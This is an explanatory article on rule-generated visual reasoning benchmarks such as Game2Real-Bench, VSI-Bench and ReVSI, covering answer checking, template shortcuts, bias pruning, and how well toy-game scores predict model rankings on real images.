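*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 toy games, such as sliding-block puzzles and Battleship, to generate nearly 24,000 questions of 65 types. Each game required its own generator and its own program for checking answers.

In return, the designers get answers that human annotators could hardly supply at this scale. In one game, a cube with a grid of symbols on each face rolls along a path, and the model has to say which grid ends up on top. For one such question, five of the six options are the same grid, rotated or reflected. The checking program replays all seven rolls and finds that only one option matches. If a puzzle has several correct solutions, such as equally short routes through a maze, the program replays the model's route and accepts it if it is legal and as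 short as possible. The check is only partly independent, because for the rolling cube it reuses the generator's rotation code, and a mistake in that code could go unnoticed.

Exact calculation also depends on an accurate scene description. VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about videos of indoor spaces, computes its answers from 3D scans of the rooms. *ReVSI* (2026) reports that these scans miss some objects that are clearly visible in the videos, mislabel others and give some doors and windows impossible heights. Its researchers rebuilt the benchmark by annotating 381 scenes themselves with professional 3D tools and checking every question. This raised the number of object labels from 65 to 504, but they acknowledge that the cost of expert annotation makes it hard to expand the benchmark much further.

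*ReVSI* also found that an answer can be right for the whole video but wrong for the frames the model sees. Many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, and the object in question may not appear in any of them. *ReVSI* therefore has separate questions and answers for different numbers of frames.

### What the rules allow

Chen and colleagues' survey of language-model benchmarks sorts dynamic benchmarks by where the new questions come from: material published after a model's training cut-off, fixed rules, language models, or a combination. It divides the rule-based ones into template-based generators, such as GSM-Symbolic, graph-based ones, such as DyVal, and table-based ones, such as S3Eval, which makes random tables and has models work out the results of random database queries. But generators for pictures often fit more than one type. CLEVR, for example, uses both graphs and templates.

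The survey names limited diversity as a weakness of fixed rules, besides the risk that models will train on published output. But rules are easier to check than questions written by a language model. The survey cites LatestEval, which uses a model to write reading questions. Human annotators found that about 10% of its items were unfaithful to the text or couldn't be answered properly.

Limited diversity can mean few wordings or few concepts. Wording seems to be the smaller problem, at least for recent models. *OpenView* (2025), a benchmark about what lies outside a picture's frame, used a language model to rephrase every question. GPT-5's score for getting both the answer and the reason right fell only from 59.7% to 59.6%. *VideoVera* (2026) reports that a video model kept its gains from training when the researchers reworded the question templates or changed the required output format.

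The question format may matter more in other cases. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), fine-tuning clearly improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions about space but made their open-ended answers less stable. Rewording questions or changing their format cannot add a concept that the designers left out.

But designers need to restrict the content if they want to change one thing at a time. When Arnould and colleagues blurred their images of chess pieces and playing cards, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout tended to count too many objects. When they made the cards overlap more, Llama 4 Scout counted too few, and its error grew with the overlap. In a mixed set of photographs, these opposite errors could partly cancel out in the average count, and it would be hard to tell what caused either one.

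### Shortcuts in template-made questions

If a generator asks the same few things about similar scenes, a model may learn to answer without looking at the images. The usual check is to test a model without the images, but this shows only what the model can already guess, not what it could learn from patterns in the test. To measure that, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a benchmark into five parts. They trained Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't see images, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested every part, each time training only on the other four.

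| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Scores are out of 100, and the changes were calculated from unrounded scores. The two template-based benchmarks, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench (another test of spatial and visual skills), had by far the largest gains. CV-Bench's gain is less certain, since it ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, probably because many of them can be answered from general knowledge, so MMMU's low figure doesn't mean that its questions need the image.

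Brown and colleagues also found where some of the patterns come from. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one. VSI-Bench also asks for the longest dimension of various objects. For dishwashers, the answers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can nearly answer from the word "dishwasher" alone. Dishwashers are already similar in size, and the template turns that similarity into a shortcut by asking the same question about all of them.

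The researchers used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Much of the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning from this training could therefore have come from patterns in the text.

Public rules made this training set easy to produce, and a developer could use them the same way to raise a model's test score. But the rules also let other researchers rerun the procedure on new scenes and find its flaws. With a private test, outsiders have to rely on whoever runs it.

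#### Removing the shortcuts

Brown and colleagues propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the most predictable questions in batches and retests the rest after each batch, because every removal changes the remaining patterns. But for the version of VSI-Bench they released, they used hand-written filters for each question type, which removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

On the questions that remained, the fine-tuned model scored 32.0 without the video and 48.7 with it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatic pruning within each question type gave a gap of between 14.1 and 14.7 points, so the hand-written rules worked better here.

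The filters also have drawbacks. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the researchers treat the shortened test as a separate benchmark. They didn't repeat their diagnosis on it. The difference between scores with and without video grew substantially for only two of the seven models they evaluated.

*ReVSI* addresses the same problem with new questions. Always answering "2" scores 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions, which give partial credit for near misses. *ReVSI* adds questions about single objects and about the total of two kinds of object, and the corresponding baseline falls to 52%.

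They then removed every frame that showed the object, so the correct count was zero. People always answered correctly, and GPT-5.2 did so 74% of the time. Six models specially trained for spatial reasoning scored at most 8.1%. These models may have learnt that zero is never the answer, because VSI-Bench never asks about fewer than two objects and most of them had trained on data made in much the same way. Their low scores therefore may not mean that they failed to use the video at all.

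#### Filtering before training

Removing questions that a model can answer from the text alone doesn't prevent the model from learning new shortcuts. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) made multiple-choice questions from a fixed set of action descriptions, such as "moving X left" and "moving X right", in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. They dropped every question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly three times in a row without the video, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then tested it on new questions from the same templates and on Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written options.

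| Test | Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same templates | video and text | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| Same templates | text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | video and text | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Perception Test | text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

The model learned something from the videos, since its accuracy with them rose by 40 points on the templates. But none of this improvement carried over to Perception Test, where only the text-only score rose. Part of that rise may be a return towards chance, because the filter had removed questions that the original model happened to guess right, but chance can't explain the 49.8% on the templates. Shin and colleagues also tried a training method that blocks much of the learning from text alone. The model improved almost as much on the template questions, so the shortcut was apparently not necessary for the high score.

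Templates don't have to leave shortcuts this large. On CLEVR, with its random attributes and balanced answers, Johnson and colleagues found that a model that read only the questions did about as well as random guessing when asked for an object's size, material, shape or colour (about 12.5%, or one in eight, for colour). VSI-Bench's designers had less control because they used real rooms, where dishwashers come in standard sizes.

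### Do toy games predict results on real images?

A test made of artificial scenes is more useful if it predicts how well models do on real ones. Task Me Anything found similar model rankings across its image sources, but it compared only six or seven models. Game2Real-Bench compares 25 models, 22 open and three proprietary. Its 1,000 game questions and 400 questions about real images and videos cover four skills: noticing fine details, spatial reasoning, satisfying several constraints at once, and planning a sequence of steps.

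The real questions come from 11 existing sources, and the researchers matched them to the games by the reasoning they require, not by appearance. For example, they paired folding a flat pattern into a cube with questions about which video frames show a piece of IKEA furniture after a given assembly step. The matches are loose, and four of the 18 games have no corresponding real questions.

The correlation between the two sets is 0.935 for both scores and rankings. When the four skills are weighted equally in the games, the correlation across the 22 open models is 0.960. It stays between 0.928 and 0.966 when any one source of real questions is left out. On the real questions that aren't multiple choice, it falls to 0.857 or 0.766, depending on how the skills are weighted.

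This is much better evidence than the earlier comparison, but the models again differ enormously in ability, with game scores from 7.9% to 73.9%, which helps to raise the correlation. The games are less helpful for choosing among strong models:

| Model | Toy games | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3 | 58.2 |
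| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40.4 | 56.3 |

These are all the models that scored above 40 on the games, and the rank correlation among them is only 0.54. With 400 real questions, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.8's fall from third place to sixth is harder to explain that way. The order can also change within one skill. On fine details, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 18 points in the games but trailed it by nine on real images.

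The study also tests whether games can improve performance on real images, but only by putting one solved game question in the prompt. It tests this on four Qwen models, using three random assignments of examples to questions. On average, the models' overall score fell by 1.3 points. Their constraint reasoning score rose by 4.9 points, and their fine-detail score fell by 4.9.

The largest gain was Qwen3.5-9B's on constraint reasoning, from 24.3% to 39.9%, but its spatial reasoning fell from 52.0% to 38.3%. Half of the real constraint questions require a plan in a structured format, so seeing a structured answer may have helped as much as the game itself. The examples were also random, and examples from a game that requires the same skill as the question might work better. Liu and colleagues released their 24,000 game questions for training but didn't train a model on them, so the gains from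 Sphinx and Trace are more relevant evidence of whether such training helps.

### Diagnosing one skill and ranking models

A narrow test does little harm when the question is also narrow. A factory that wants a model to count parts on a conveyor belt can test counting under its own lighting and leave out reading and planning. The test still has to resemble the job, since counting results for chess pieces may not hold for overlapping cards.

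An overall ranking depends on how much weight the designers give each skill. Arnould and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini located a single chess piece on a small board 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the larger GPT-4.1. On boards with 10 to 21 pieces, the larger model counted correctly 54% of the time and the mini version 40%. Each result is useful to someone who needs that skill, but a benchmark that combined them into one score would rank GPT-4.1 first if more than about 52% of the questions were about counting, and GPT-4.1 mini first otherwise.

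The same thing happens in Game2Real-Bench's overall score, where GPT-5.6 Sol leads Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.8 to 59.6. The games supply 1,000 of the 1,400 questions, so they account for most of the score. Gemini is slightly ahead on the real images alone.

Changing the questions within each skill can also reverse a ranking. On VSI-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B averages 61.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 60.5. On ReVSI, which keeps most of the same tasks but corrects the annotations and balances the answers better, Qwen drops to 53.3 and Gemini scores 60.9. Generating more questions with the original rules would have made the first ranking more precise but no fairer. Johnson and colleagues recommended from the start that researchers use CLEVR together with other VQA datasets to study a model's general reasoning ability.
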